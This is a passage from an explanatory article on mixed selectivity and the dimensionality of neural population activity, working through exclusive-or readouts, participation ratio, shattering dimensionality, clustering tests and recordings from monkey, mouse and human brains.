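A neuron with pure selectivity responds to only one of the variables. For example, a neuron with firing rate 10a fires at 10 Hz when a is 1 and is otherwise silent. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity, such as 5a + 5b, responds to both variables with no interaction (c₃ = 0). A neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity, such as 10ab, has an interaction. Unit C in the toy population of coloured bars is also nonlinear, with an interaction of 10 − 2 − 2 + 7 = 13. Chang and Tsao's face cells are close to linear because they roughly compute a weighted sum of facial features.

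Recordings are noisy, so an estimate of c₃ is never exactly zero. Tye and colleagues describe a test in which researchers fit the regression with and without the interaction, then check whether the interaction significantly improves predictions of held-out responses. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* sorts neurons similarly, using the content of an animal's gaze and its social state as the two variables.

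A cell with mixed selectivity can be very specific. If it fires for only one combination of features, its response has a large interaction between those features. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* gives the "Jennifer Aniston" neurons as a familiar example, on the view that such a cell responds to "female", "actress" and "blonde-haired" together but to none of them individually.

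### Why neurons without an interaction can't support exclusive-or

The mouse should refuse the fruit when exactly one of a and b is 1, because then the breath and the fruit don't match. Logicians call this function exclusive-or. Suppose a downstream neuron has to fire in those two conditions and stay silent in the others, using three neurons that have no interaction:

| Condition | 10a | 10b | 5a + 5b | Exclusive-or |
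|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| a only | 10 | 0 | 5 | yes |
| b only | 0 | 10 | 5 | yes |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 | no |

No linear readout of these neurons can do it. In each column, the responses to "a only" and "b only" have the same total as the responses to "neither" and "both", because that is what c₃ = 0 means. Let L be the readout's weighted sum in each condition. Whatever the weights are,

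L(a only) + L(b only) = L(neither) + L(both)

Exclusive-or requires both terms on the left to exceed the threshold θ, so the left side must be greater than 2θ. It also requires both terms on the right to be no more than θ, so the right side can be at most 2θ. The two sides are equal, so they can't meet both requirements. Adding more neurons with no interaction wouldn't help, because the proof applies to any number of them.

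In activity space, the four points are the corners of a flat parallelogram, and exclusive-or puts opposite corners in the same class. The diagonals cross in the middle, so no plane can separate the two classes.

The activity of 10a and 10b together identifies exactly which condition the mouse was in, so the population contains the information needed to compute exclusive-or. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, compare this with the retina, which has all the information needed to recognise an object, although only complicated circuits can extract it in a useful form. They treat a linear readout as a conservative test of whether information is available to the next stage. A more powerful readout could compute exclusive-or from pure neurons, but it would have to mix a and b nonlinearly itself, one step later.

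### One extra neuron, and four uses for it

Adding the neuron 10ab solves the problem. The readout

(10a) + (10b) − 2·(10ab)

gives 10 when exactly one of the variables is 1, and 0 otherwise. The same three neurons support other readouts too, all with a threshold of 5:

| Readout fires for | Weight on 10a | Weight on 10b | Weight on 10ab | Sums for neither, a only, b only, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
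| Exactly one of a and b | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0, 10, 10, 0 |
| At least one of a and b | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0, 10, 10, 10 |
| Both a and b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 10 |
| a, whatever b is | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 10, 0, 10 |

Anyone looking for this neuron's preferred stimulus would label it "a and b together". The label is correct and complete, because the neuron is silent in the other three conditions. Yet the neuron's weight is positive in the readout for "both" and negative in the readout for exclusive-or. In the exclusive-or readout, it cancels the input from the other two neurons when both are active, and it is silent whenever the output is yes.

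By the argument from sums, any readout that uses these three neurons for exclusive-or must give 10ab a negative weight, and any readout for the opposite grouping, in which breath and fruit match, must give it a positive one. If one downstream neuron made the mouse eat and another made it refuse, they would have to give the 10ab neuron weights of opposite sign, so an accurate label for that neuron doesn't determine its role.

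Neurons with very different labels can also make the same contribution. For example, we could replace the 10ab neuron with one that fires at 10 Hz only when a and b are both 0, labelled "neither a nor b". Its response is 10 − 10a − 10b + 10ab, which includes the same interaction. A readout can recover 10ab by adding 10a and 10b and subtracting the constant, so the new population supports exactly the same groupings as the old one.

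*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons for flexible navigation decisions* reports neurons of this kind in animals whose task had the same structure as the mouse's choice. The animals had to combine a remembered cue with what they currently saw to know which way to turn for a reward, so the reward's direction was an exclusive-or of the two. Some neurons responded to a single combination of memory and view, and a relatively small number of them accurately represented the reward's direction.

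### Labels that look like combinations

Now take two more neurons, 5a + 5b and 5 + 5a − 5b.

| Condition | 5a + 5b | 5 + 5a − 5b |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 5 |
| a only | 5 | 10 |
| b only | 5 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 5 |

By their largest responses, these neurons are "a and b" and "a without b", so they look like detectors of two combinations. But neither has an interaction, and adding or subtracting them gives back the separate variables:

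(5a + 5b) + (5 + 5a − 5b) − 5 = 10a

(5a + 5b) − (5 + 5a − 5b) + 5 = 10b

Any linear readout of the pure neurons 10a and 10b therefore has an exact counterpart that uses these two, so a linear readout still can't compute exclusive-or. Plotted against each other, the responses of the pure neurons form a square with sides of 10. Plotting 5 + 5a − 5b on the horizontal axis and 5a + 5b on the vertical axis gives the same square rotated by 45°, shrunk to sides of about 7, and shifted. This changes both neurons' labels without changing the information or the available readouts.

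The neurons 5a + 5b and 10ab have the same preferred stimulus and the same peak rate of 10 Hz, so a label based on the peak would be the same for both. Their responses differ only when a or b is present alone, in which case 5a + 5b responds at 5 Hz and 10ab doesn't respond. Adding 5a + 5b to the pure neurons makes no new grouping available, while adding 10ab makes exclusive-or possible.

For the rotated pair's points to be as far apart as the pure pair's, both of its neurons would have to fire √2 times as fast, which takes 41% more spikes on average over the four conditions. Tye and colleagues point out that, in general, pure and linear mixed populations are equivalent for a linear readout, but pure neurons use less energy because firing rates can't be negative. That is a reason to expect some specialised neurons even if the readouts don't need them.

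The choice of variables also affects the classification. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) note in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* that a neuron that responds to the size and the probability of a reward counts as mixed, but might count as unmixed if the researcher measured the value of the action instead. In the mouse example, suppose a researcher described each condition by a and "match", which is 1 when the breath and the fruit agree, instead of by a and b. A neuron that fired for every match would now have pure selectivity, and a neuron whose response is 10b would have nonlinear mixed selectivity, even though their activity would be the same. The dimensionality of the condition points, which is the number of independent directions they occupy, doesn't depend on which of these variables the researcher uses.

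### How fast the gap grows

With two binary variables, a neuron with an interaction seems to be worth very little. There are 16 ways to sort four conditions into yes and no, counting all-yes and all-no, and a linear readout of pure neurons can make 14 of them. Only exclusive-or and its opposite are missing. With more variables, though, the missing groupings soon outnumber the available ones:

| Binary variables | Conditions | Possible groupings | Available from pure neurons | Share |
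|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 | 41% |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 94,572 | 0.002% |

Linear mixed neurons don't add to these counts. A population needs eleven independent directions beyond the four that pure neurons supply to make all 65,536 groupings of four variables available. Six of these correspond to interactions between pairs of variables, four to interactions among triples, and one to the interaction among all four.

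A thousand copies of the neuron "a and b" would supply only one of those directions, so Fusi and colleagues name diversity among neurons as a second requirement for high dimensionality, alongside nonlinear mixing. They also show that the gap exists for variables with more than two values. Two variables with ten values each give 100 conditions, which can occupy up to 99 independent directions, but pure neurons can spread them over at most 18.

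An animal may not need many of these groupings, since most of the 65,536 would be arbitrary lists of conditions that no task requires. Tye and colleagues say that a network trained for one particular task may need only a few specific nonlinear neurons, so it can compute something complicated without high dimensionality. In their view, having every grouping available helps an animal that doesn't know what its next task will be. The animal can learn the new task with a simple learning rule that adjusts only the weights of a readout and leaves the rest of the population unchanged. The counts in the table therefore measure a population's flexibility, but not how much of it an animal uses.

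### What mixing costs in generalisation

A test of cross-condition generalisation checks whether a readout trained to report a only on trials where b is 0 still works when b is 1. A readout of the pure neuron 10a passes, because b doesn't affect that neuron. A readout of the rotated pair also passes, because the two neurons' responses add up to 5 when a is 0 and 15 when a is 1, whatever b is.

Now suppose the population has one neuron for each condition, and each neuron fires at 10 Hz in its own condition only. A readout trained with b at 0 learns a positive weight for the "a only" neuron and a negative weight for the "neither" neuron. When b changes to 1, both of those neurons go silent. The two neurons that fire instead still have weights of zero because they never fired during training, so the readout's sum is 0 whether a is present or not. This population supports all 16 groupings, but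 the readout has to learn to detect a separately for each value of b.

The population of 10a, 10b and 10ab is in between. If the readout is trained with b at 0, it relies on 10a and still works perfectly when b is 1. If it is trained with b at 1, however, 10a and 10ab always fire together. A readout that weights them equally then gets sums of 0 and 20, so its threshold is set at 10. When b returns to 0, the presence of a gives a sum of 10, exactly at the threshold.

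*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compares two model populations. One, with random nonlinear mixing, separates conditions well but generalises poorly, while the other, with structured, minimal selectivity, generalises well but separates conditions poorly. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi analysed this trade-off in 2013, and it seems to depend partly on what fraction of neurons respond to each input. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* discusses this for fruit flies, which have about 2,000 Kenyon cells for learning about odours. If each odour activated a single cell, the fly would miss the odour whenever that cell failed to respond, and would have no basis for treating similar odours alike. When each odour activates a small group of cells instead, similar odours can share some of them.

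### Does mixing make a population more or less reliable?

Suppose each neuron's firing rate has independent, normally distributed noise from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 3 Hz. Reading a from the neuron that fires at 10a Hz, with a threshold of 5 Hz, gives the wrong answer about 5% of the time. The exclusive-or readout, with weights of 1, 1 and −2, combines the noise of three neurons and doubles the third neuron's noise, so the standard deviation rises to 3·√6, or about 7.3 Hz. This readout is wrong about 25% of the time.

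Exclusive-or is much easier to read out when the population has one neuron per condition. A readout with positive weights on "a only" and "b only" and negative weights on the other two gives sums of 10 and −10. The standard deviation is 6, so the error rate is about 5%, the same as for reading a from 10a. A readout from mixed neurons can therefore have high or low sensitivity to noise, depending on which neurons the population has and what the readout must compute.

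Kaufman and colleagues consider sensitivity to noise a drawback, because modest changes in firing can correspond to very different encodings, but they add that the extra space between points helps some readouts. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports that adding noise to a simulated network removed complex selectivity faster than simple selectivity, and that the network's performance fell along with its mixed selectivity.

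The most detailed case for mixing comes from Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*. They consider stimuli with K features, each of which can take n values. In a code of order O, each neuron responds to one particular combination of O feature values, and the population has a neuron for every such combination. An order of 1 gives what they call a pure code (they also count linear mixing as pure). Write D for the number of neurons, P for the energy spent on spikes and Δ for the smallest distance between the population's responses to two stimuli. Then

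D = C(K, O)·nᴼ

P = C(K, O)

Δ² = 2·C(K−1, O−1)

Δ²/P = 2O/K

Here C(K, O) is the number of ways to choose O features from K. A larger Δ means it takes more noise to turn one response into another, so the last line shows that more mixing separates responses more for the same spiking energy. The table gives the results for three features with ten values each.

| Order of the code | Neurons needed | Squared distance per unit of energy |
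|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure) | 30 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 300 | 1.33 |
| 3 (fully mixed) | 1,000 | 2 |

Johnston and colleagues estimated that, with five values per feature and fairly low noise, pure codes make several orders of magnitude more errors than the best mixed code. But the mixed codes need many more neurons, and neurons use energy even when they are silent. When Johnston and colleagues included that energy, pure codes could do better if the total energy was small, but some mixed code was always better once the total reached n²K² in their units.

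Pure codes also do better in some cases where the size of an error matters more than how often errors happen. In a fully mixed code with narrow tuning, every wrong stimulus is equally easy to confuse with the right one, so an estimate of a sound's direction could be off by 10° or by 180°. A pure code makes more errors, but they tend to be smaller, and its average squared error is lower when little energy is available. Broader tuning reduces the mixed code's disadvantage by making its errors more likely to be small.

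Johnston and colleagues describe a case in bats that fits this trade-off. Neurons that track the direction of a bat's head can encode its horizontal and vertical angles separately or in combination. They shift towards mixed selectivity when the bat is manoeuvring quickly and there is little time to average out noise, and towards pure selectivity on long, steady flights.

If mixing improves reliability, it should also occur where it doesn't help with a task. Johnston and colleagues analyzed recordings from monkeys that had to remember the category of a moving pattern and, on some trials, make an unrelated eye movement. In the lateral intraparietal area, 31 of 61 neurons responded to combinations of category and eye movement, although the task gave the monkeys no reason to combine the two. This is consistent with the reliability explanation, but the mixing could also be a side effect of how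 neurons connect.

### How circuits could produce mixing

A neuron doesn't need special machinery to mix variables nonlinearly. If it adds up the inputs 10a and 10b and fires only by the amount that the total exceeds 10, its response is

max(0, 10a + 10b − 10) = 10ab

If its weights were halved and its threshold removed, the neuron would respond with 5a + 5b. So the same two inputs can produce linear or nonlinear mixing, depending on whether the neuron works in the linear part of its range. Tye and colleagues say that the usual nonlinear relation between a neuron's input current and its firing rate is enough to produce nonlinear mixing, and that dendrites (the branches that receive its inputs) and synapses can add further nonlinearities.

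The inputs can also be chosen at random. Frank Rosenblatt's original perceptron, an early neural network he described in 1962, had a middle layer randomly connected to its inputs. According to Tye and colleagues, the units in that layer had mixed selectivity and let a linear readout separate classes that it couldn't have separated from the raw inputs. Fusi and colleagues note that the fruit fly's connections to its Kenyon cells look as though they could work this way. *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks* reports simulations in which random connections combined with strong nonlinearities in the dendrites could support mixed selectivity for three to four inputs.

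Random wiring probably doesn't fully explain mixed selectivity in the cortex. Johnston and colleagues cite work in which prefrontal neurons had more diverse mixed selectivity than random connections would produce. A model matched the recordings better when it also had Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.

To the extent that the wiring is random, though, a neuron's preferred combination is an accident. The neuron may become useful only when a readout learns a weight for it, and another animal may have no neuron with the same preference. Studying the preferred stimulus more closely wouldn't reveal what the neuron is for, because its role wasn't settled when it acquired that preference.

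A brain can't mix every variable with every other. Twenty binary variables have 2²⁰ combinations, so a population would need about a million neurons to reach the maximum dimensionality. If the variables belong to two separate tasks with ten variables each, about 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 neurons are enough. Tye and colleagues propose that the brain reduces the number of neurons it needs by controlling which variables get mixed at any moment. Oscillations could do this by making some groups of neurons more excitable together. Chemicals such as dopamine could also do it, because they affect only cells with the right receptors. In part of the rodent prefrontal cortex, for example, raising dopamine made information about unpleasant events, but not rewards, clearer in the neurons that project to one brainstem region.

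If this kind of control is common, a neuron may mix a and b during one task and two other variables during the next. A label based on its preferred stimulus during the first task would be accurate for that task but might be wrong for the second.

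## How is the dimensionality of population activity measured?

The formulas for neurons 10a, 10b and 10ab made it easy to see which of them supplied the interaction. In a recording, researchers have only noisy firing rates, often from hundreds of neurons, and have to work out from these how many independent directions the population uses and what a readout could do with those directions.

### Two ways to read one table

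All the methods start from a table of average responses, like the one for units A, B and C and the coloured bars. Kaufman and colleagues describe reading such a table either one condition at a time, which gives the points in activity space, or one neuron at a time, which gives points in a space of response profiles with one axis per condition. In the second space, unit A is the point (9, 9, 1, 1), and neurons with similar tuning curves lie close together.

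The arrangement of the conditions determines what a linear readout can do. The population is categorical if its neurons fall into distinct groups whose members have similar response profiles, which we can see from how the neurons are arranged.

The two views are linked because a table has the same number of independent rows as independent columns. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* that if a population consists of k groups of identical neurons, a readout effectively draws on only k neurons, so the conditions can't occupy more than k dimensions.

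Low dimensionality doesn't imply groups, though. If a thousand neurons each respond with a random mixture of a and b, with no interaction, they form no groups, yet their condition points all lie on a plane. The link may be tighter in some circuits. Langdon (2025), in *Embedding dimension of neural manifolds and the structure of mixed selectivity*, reports a proof that, in a class of recurrent network models, the number of functional cell types converges to n as the variance outside the first n dimensions shrinks to zero.

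### Participation ratio

The most common summary of dimensionality measures how evenly the variance is spread over different directions:

1. Subtract each neuron's average over all conditions from its responses.
2. Compute the variance of each neuron across conditions and the covariance of each pair.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ of that covariance matrix. These are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the direction in which the condition points vary most.
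4. Compute the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ².

The participation ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5, for eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, and 100/34, or about 2.9, for eigenvalues of 4, 3 and 3. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly k.

Calculating the participation ratio doesn't require finding the individual eigenvalues. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the neurons' variances, and the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries in the covariance matrix. Units A, B and C have variances of 16, 9 and 11.7. The covariance is 0 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 2.25 for B and C. The participation ratio is therefore 36.7² / 501.7, or about 2.7 out of a possible 3. Without unit C, it would be 1.9. Replacing C with a second copy of A would reduce it to 1.5, because more of the variance would lie in a single direction.

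A single number can't describe the whole shape of population activity. In *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, Wang, Mai and colleagues compare eigenvalues of 7, 7, 1 with eigenvalues of 9, 3, 3. Both sets have a participation ratio of 2.27, but the first describes a shape like a thick pancake and the second a shape like a cigar.

The participation ratio also depends on how many neurons the experimenters recorded. Suppose every neuron has a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.1 or −0.1, so that each squared covariance is 0.01. For N neurons, the shortcut gives

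N² / (N + 0.01·N·(N − 1))

Here the participation ratio is about 9 for ten neurons, 50 for a hundred and 91 for a thousand, and it never exceeds 100. Wang and colleagues found the same growth and levelling off when they sampled different numbers of cells from recordings of whole zebrafish brains. Comparing the participation ratios of two brain areas is therefore misleading unless the samples are the same size or both are large enough for the ratio to have levelled off.

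### Shattering dimensionality

Shattering dimensionality is closer to what a downstream neuron could do. Rigotti and colleagues used an early form of it in 2013, in work on the monkey prefrontal cortex:

1. Pick one way of sorting the conditions into yes and no.
2. Train a linear readout to make that grouping, using some of the trials from every condition.
3. Test the readout on the remaining trials, and count a success if its accuracy passes a chosen level.
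4. Repeat for every grouping, and compute d = log₂(number of successes).

With c conditions there are 2ᶜ groupings, so d can't be larger than c. Pure neurons support 14 groupings for two binary variables, which gives a d of 3.8 out of 4, and 1,882 groupings for four variables, which gives 10.9 out of 16. With four variables, pure neurons fail to support 97% of the groupings, a loss that d understates because it is a logarithm. The value of d also differs from the number of axes that the condition points span. With two variables, pure neurons have a d of 3.8, although their four condition points lie on a plane.

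In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) used a version that needs no accuracy threshold. They averaged the accuracy of the readouts over all balanced groupings, which have equal numbers of conditions on each side. Eight conditions have 35 such groupings. The average runs from 0.5, when every readout is at chance, to 1, but it can hide a failure. With two binary variables and noiseless pure neurons, a readout that decodes a and b perfectly but exclusive-or only at chance still averages 0.83.

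### Cross-condition generalisation and parallelism

Both versions of shattering dimensionality train the readout on trials from every condition. Cross-condition generalisation leaves whole conditions out of training, as when the readout of *a* was trained only on trials where *b* was 0. With eight conditions, Bernardi and colleagues trained each readout on three conditions from each side of a grouping and tested it on the remaining two. The score is the average accuracy over all 16 ways of choosing the two held-out conditions.

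A score well below the chance level of 0.5 is informative. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports an example in humans.

The researchers trained a readout to tell from hippocampal activity whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen, then tested it on the positions of two prey. It was right 73% of the time for the prey the person had chosen and 32% of the time for the other. The second result means the population encoded left and right along a similar direction but with the sign reversed, so flipping the readout's answers would make it right 68% of the time.

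The parallelism score measures the same property without training a readout. To compute it for the variable a, draw an arrow in activity space from each condition without a to a matching condition with a, then average the cosines of the angles between pairs of arrows. If a changes the activity in the same way whatever b is, the arrows are parallel and the score is 1. Eight conditions give four arrows, so there are six cosines to average. Bernardi and colleagues didn't assume they knew which conditions matched, so they tried all 24 pairings and kept the highest average.

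A high parallelism score usually goes with good generalisation but doesn't guarantee it, because the score doesn't measure noise or the length of the arrows. If the held-out conditions are much closer together than the training conditions, a readout's threshold can be in the wrong place for them.

The table shows these measures for four small populations that encode a and b. The generalisation scores assume no noise, and a point exactly on the threshold counts as half right. The last column gives the width of the gap in activity space between the two classes of exclusive-or.

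| Neurons | Participation ratio | Balanced groupings available | Generalisation for a | Parallelism for a | Gap for exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a, 10b | 2.0 | 2 of 3 | 100% | 1 | none |
| 10a, 10b, 2ab | 2.0 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 0.98 | 1.0 Hz |
| 10a, 10b, 10ab | 2.1 | 3 of 3 | 88% | 0.71 | 4.1 Hz |
| One per condition, each firing at 10 Hz | 3.0 | 3 of 3 | 50% | 0 | 10 Hz |

With the weak interaction neuron, 2*ab*, in the population, every grouping is available and a readout for *a* still generalises. But the readout for exclusive-or is sensitive to noise, because it has to give 2*ab* a weight of −10, which multiplies that neuron's noise by ten. If each neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 Hz, this readout is wrong about 43% of the time, compared with 5% for a readout of *a*. Getting its error down to 5% would take about a hundred copies of each neuron,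 all with independent noise.

The weak neuron barely changes the participation ratio. The direction that makes exclusive-or possible accounts for only 0.5% of the variance, so a researcher who kept the two largest components and treated the rest as noise would discard that direction.

### A hidden rule in the monkey brain

Bernardi and colleagues applied these measures to two monkeys doing a task with a hidden rule. A monkey held down a button, saw one of four fractal images, and had to either release the button or keep holding it. For two of the images, the correct response earned a drink. After 50 to 70 trials, without warning, the correct action reversed for all four images and the reward changed for two. Four images under two sets of rules, or contexts, make eight conditions. Of the 35 balanced groupings of these conditions, three correspond to context, action and reward value.

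On the trials that the team analysed, nothing on the screen showed the monkeys which context they were in. Even so, once they had experienced a switch with at least one image, they did better than chance on images they hadn't yet seen under the new rules.

The team recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. They analysed two 900 ms windows, one ending before any response to the image and the other starting 100 ms after the image appeared. In the earlier window, "value" and "action" refer to the previous trial.

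| Area | Shattering dimensionality, before and after the image | Generalised before the image | Generalised after the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.70, 0.88 | context, value | context, value, action |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal | 0.75, 0.89 | context, value, action | value, action |
| Anterior cingulate | 0.74, 0.88 | context, value, action | value, action, weakly context |

In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an ordinary readout could identify the context with about 90% accuracy after the image appeared, but generalisation across conditions was at chance. The activity contained information about the context, but a readout would have to learn to extract it separately for different conditions.

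To test whether the populations encoded only context, value and action as three separate variables, the team simulated populations that did. They put the eight conditions at the corners of a box and adjusted the lengths of its sides until the three variables generalised as well as in the recordings. In all 100 simulations for each area, the shattering dimensionality was lower than in the recordings. The real geometry is therefore more like a distorted box, in the way that the neuron 2ab distorts the flat square formed by 10a and 10b.

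They also tested the measures on an artificial network where they knew the answer. They trained it to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. A readout of its last hidden layer could decode all 35 possible splits of the digits into two groups of four, but only the two trained splits generalised above chance.

The link to behaviour is less convincing. Generalisation for context was significantly lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, while the accuracy of ordinary readouts was not. But the drops were about the same size in the two prefrontal areas, where generalisation fell by 0.07 in both and ordinary accuracy fell by 0.06 and 0.05. The drop in ordinary accuracy may have missed significance only because that measure was about three times as uncertain.

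In a commentary that shares the preprint's title, *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Walters (2020) asked how the team could tell context from time, since trials from one context came in a block. The contexts alternated many times in a session, so a slow drift in activity couldn't easily produce the result, but something that persists from one trial to the next might. Also, the held-out conditions were left out only when training the readout, and the monkeys had seen all of them many times.

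Generalisation can change within the same brain area. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, a readout of context trained on one pair of colours worked on a different pair by the end of learning. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* reports that high-frequency stimulation raised the dimensionality of cortical activity before a movement and made readouts generalise less well.

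### Testing for groups of neurons

To find out whether a population is categorical, researchers check whether its neurons' response profiles form distinct clusters. They often start by running a clustering algorithm, sorting the neurons by cluster and plotting their responses as a coloured grid. The clear blocks that usually appear don't by themselves show that the population is categorical, because the algorithm divides any set of points into groups, and sorting by group puts similar neurons side by side even if there is no gap between the groups.

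The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. In its usual form, it compares a neuron's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, d₁, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, d₂:

s = (d₂ − d₁) / max(d₁, d₂)

Suppose four neurons differ only in how strongly they respond to a, with strengths of 0, 1, 9 and 10. If the two weakest form one cluster and the two strongest form another, their average score is 0.89. Four neurons with strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3, clustered the same way, still score 0.47, even though the gap between the clusters is no wider than the gaps within them. A positive score is therefore not enough to show that neurons form groups, and researchers also need to know what score a population without groups would get.

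Posani and colleagues built that comparison into their analysis of recordings from the mouse cortex:

1. Describe each neuron by eight numbers, which give its sensitivity to eight variables such as the side of the stimulus, the mouse's choice and its whisking.
2. Cluster the neurons, choosing the number of clusters that gives the highest silhouette score.
3. Generate the same number of artificial neurons from a single Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. This cloud has no groups.
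4. Cluster the artificial neurons in the same way and record their score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and check whether the real score stands out from the artificial ones.

Matching the covariance matters because a long, thin cloud can look clustered when it isn't. If most neurons respond strongly to whisking and weakly to everything else, an algorithm will split the cloud into "whisking up" and "whisking down" groups. When Posani and colleagues sorted artificial neurons matched to the primary visual cortex, some of the blocks from the real plot were still visible, although the real neurons scored higher. In one prefrontal area, the sorted plot also showed apparent clusters, but the real neurons scored no higher than the Gaussian cloud.

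Kaufman and colleagues list several other tests, including PAIRS (projection angle index of response similarity). PAIRS treats each neuron's response profile as a direction, measures the angle to its nearest neighbours, and compares the typical angle with that of random directions. If four neurons point at 0°, 10°, 90° and 100° in a plane, each has a neighbour 10° away, whereas four random directions would have an average nearest-neighbour angle of 45°. PAIRS draws its random directions from a round cloud, so data that form a stretched cloud can look clustered even when they aren't. The elliptical version, ePAIRS, corrects for this by giving the random cloud the same covariance as the data. Posani and colleagues modelled their comparison on ePAIRS.

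A negative result from any of these tests is hard to interpret when the response profiles have many dimensions, because the tests quickly lose the power to detect groups. Kaufman and colleagues recommend running a power analysis with each test to show how strong the grouping would have to be for the test to detect it.

### Conditions, noise and pooled neurons

The number of conditions in an experiment limits how many dimensions it can find. Three points always lie on a plane, and eight conditions can occupy at most seven dimensions, however complicated the population is. Adding conditions helps only if they are different enough. Kaufman and colleagues give the example of dividing a continuous variable, such as stimulus strength, into bins. A neuron with a smooth tuning curve responds similarly in neighbouring bins, so twenty bins may provide far fewer than twenty independent conditions. This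 makes it hard to determine the maximum dimensionality, and therefore to judge whether a measured value is high or low.

Noise can push the result either way. The measured averages of 10a and 10b neurons never form a perfectly flat parallelogram, because each average includes some leftover noise. With enough neurons, a readout can use that noise to separate exclusive-or on the trials it was trained on, so testing on other trials is essential. On those trials, noise can instead hide a real but weak interaction.

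Another problem is that few labs can record hundreds of neurons at once in several areas. Bernardi and colleagues recorded small sets in many sessions and combined them. They built each artificial trial by taking each neuron's response from a randomly chosen trial of the same condition. They acknowledge that this removes any noise that neurons share.

Suppose a readout averages a hundred neurons that all respond with 10a, each with noise of 3 Hz. If the noise is independent, as it is in pooled data, the average has noise of 0.3 Hz. If each pair of neurons has a noise correlation of 0.1, the average has noise of 1 Hz, so the pooled data would make the readout look much too reliable. Pooled data would make other readouts look less reliable than they are. For example, the exclusive-or readout with weights of 1, 1 and −2 cancels any noise that all three neurons share equally, an advantage that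 doesn't show up in pooled data.

Pooling can also create false clusters, since something about one animal or day may make the neurons from that session resemble each other. Posani and colleagues therefore counted only clusters that no single session dominated.

### Ten thousand neurons and 2,800 images

In 2019, Stringer and colleagues published an experiment that avoided several of these limits. They recorded around 10,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of mice and showed each mouse about 2,800 natural images, twice each. There are too many ways to group 2,800 conditions to test them all, so they studied the eigenvalues instead. They reported that the eigenvalues follow a power law. When directions are ranked by variance, the variance along the i-th direction is proportional to 1/i. The tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and the thousandth has a thousandth,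 with no point at which the signal stops.

One proposed explanation for the slope is a trade-off between efficiency and smoothness. A population carries the most information if its variance is spread evenly over many directions. But if the variance falls off more slowly than 1/i, the code stops being smooth, and tiny changes in an image can produce large changes in activity. A slope of 1 would give the most efficient code that is still smooth.

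Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. The original method used the two showings of each image to separate signal from noise, but it measured the signal along directions that noise had tilted. In simulations with a known slope, the original method underestimated it. Their method estimates the averages of λ, λ², λ³ and so on without that bias, then finds the eigenvalues that best fit those averages. In all seven recordings, two slopes fitted better than one. The slope was about 0.5 for the first ten directions and about 1.2 after that, and neither is the special value of 1.

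By one measure, this makes the visual cortex higher-dimensional than a slope of 1 would imply, but by another it is lower-dimensional. The participation ratio was 1.68 times higher, while the number of directions needed to capture 75% of the variance fell from 902 to 357. Variance is spread more evenly across the first ten directions than it would be with a slope of 1, which raises the participation ratio. It then falls faster across the later directions, so fewer are needed to reach 75%. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes the representation as "substantially lower-dimensional".

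Different measures of dimensionality give different values even when the variance along the i-th principal component falls exactly as 1/i. With 10,000 neurons, the participation ratio is about 58, but capturing 75% of the variance takes nearly 900 directions. Two papers that report "the dimensionality" of a brain area without naming the estimator could therefore differ by a factor of fifteen on the same data.

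It isn't clear how far the mouse results extend to other animals. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a slope close to 1 in macaques, but it used only 166 neurons and the method that Pospisil and Pillow criticise.

Their reanalysis also compared single neurons with the leading directions, each of which is a weighted sum of many neurons' activity. The first ten directions had on average 7.7 times the signal-to-noise ratio of a typical neuron. According to the journal version, both classical models and deep networks predicted activity along the leading directions more than 25% better than that of single neurons. Some of these directions had familiar preferences for orientation and spatial frequency, but others, often including the largest, fitted the classical models poorly.

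## What did the prefrontal cortex recordings show?

In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues looked for mixed selectivity in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys and asked whether the monkeys' behaviour depended on it. The recordings came from a short-term memory experiment that Warden and Miller had described in *Task-Dependent Changes in Short-Term Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex* (2010).

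### Two objects and two tests

A trial began when the monkey grasped a bar and looked at the centre of a screen. An object appeared, then after a short delay a different object, and then came a second delay. The monkey had to remember both objects and their order, and one of two tests followed:

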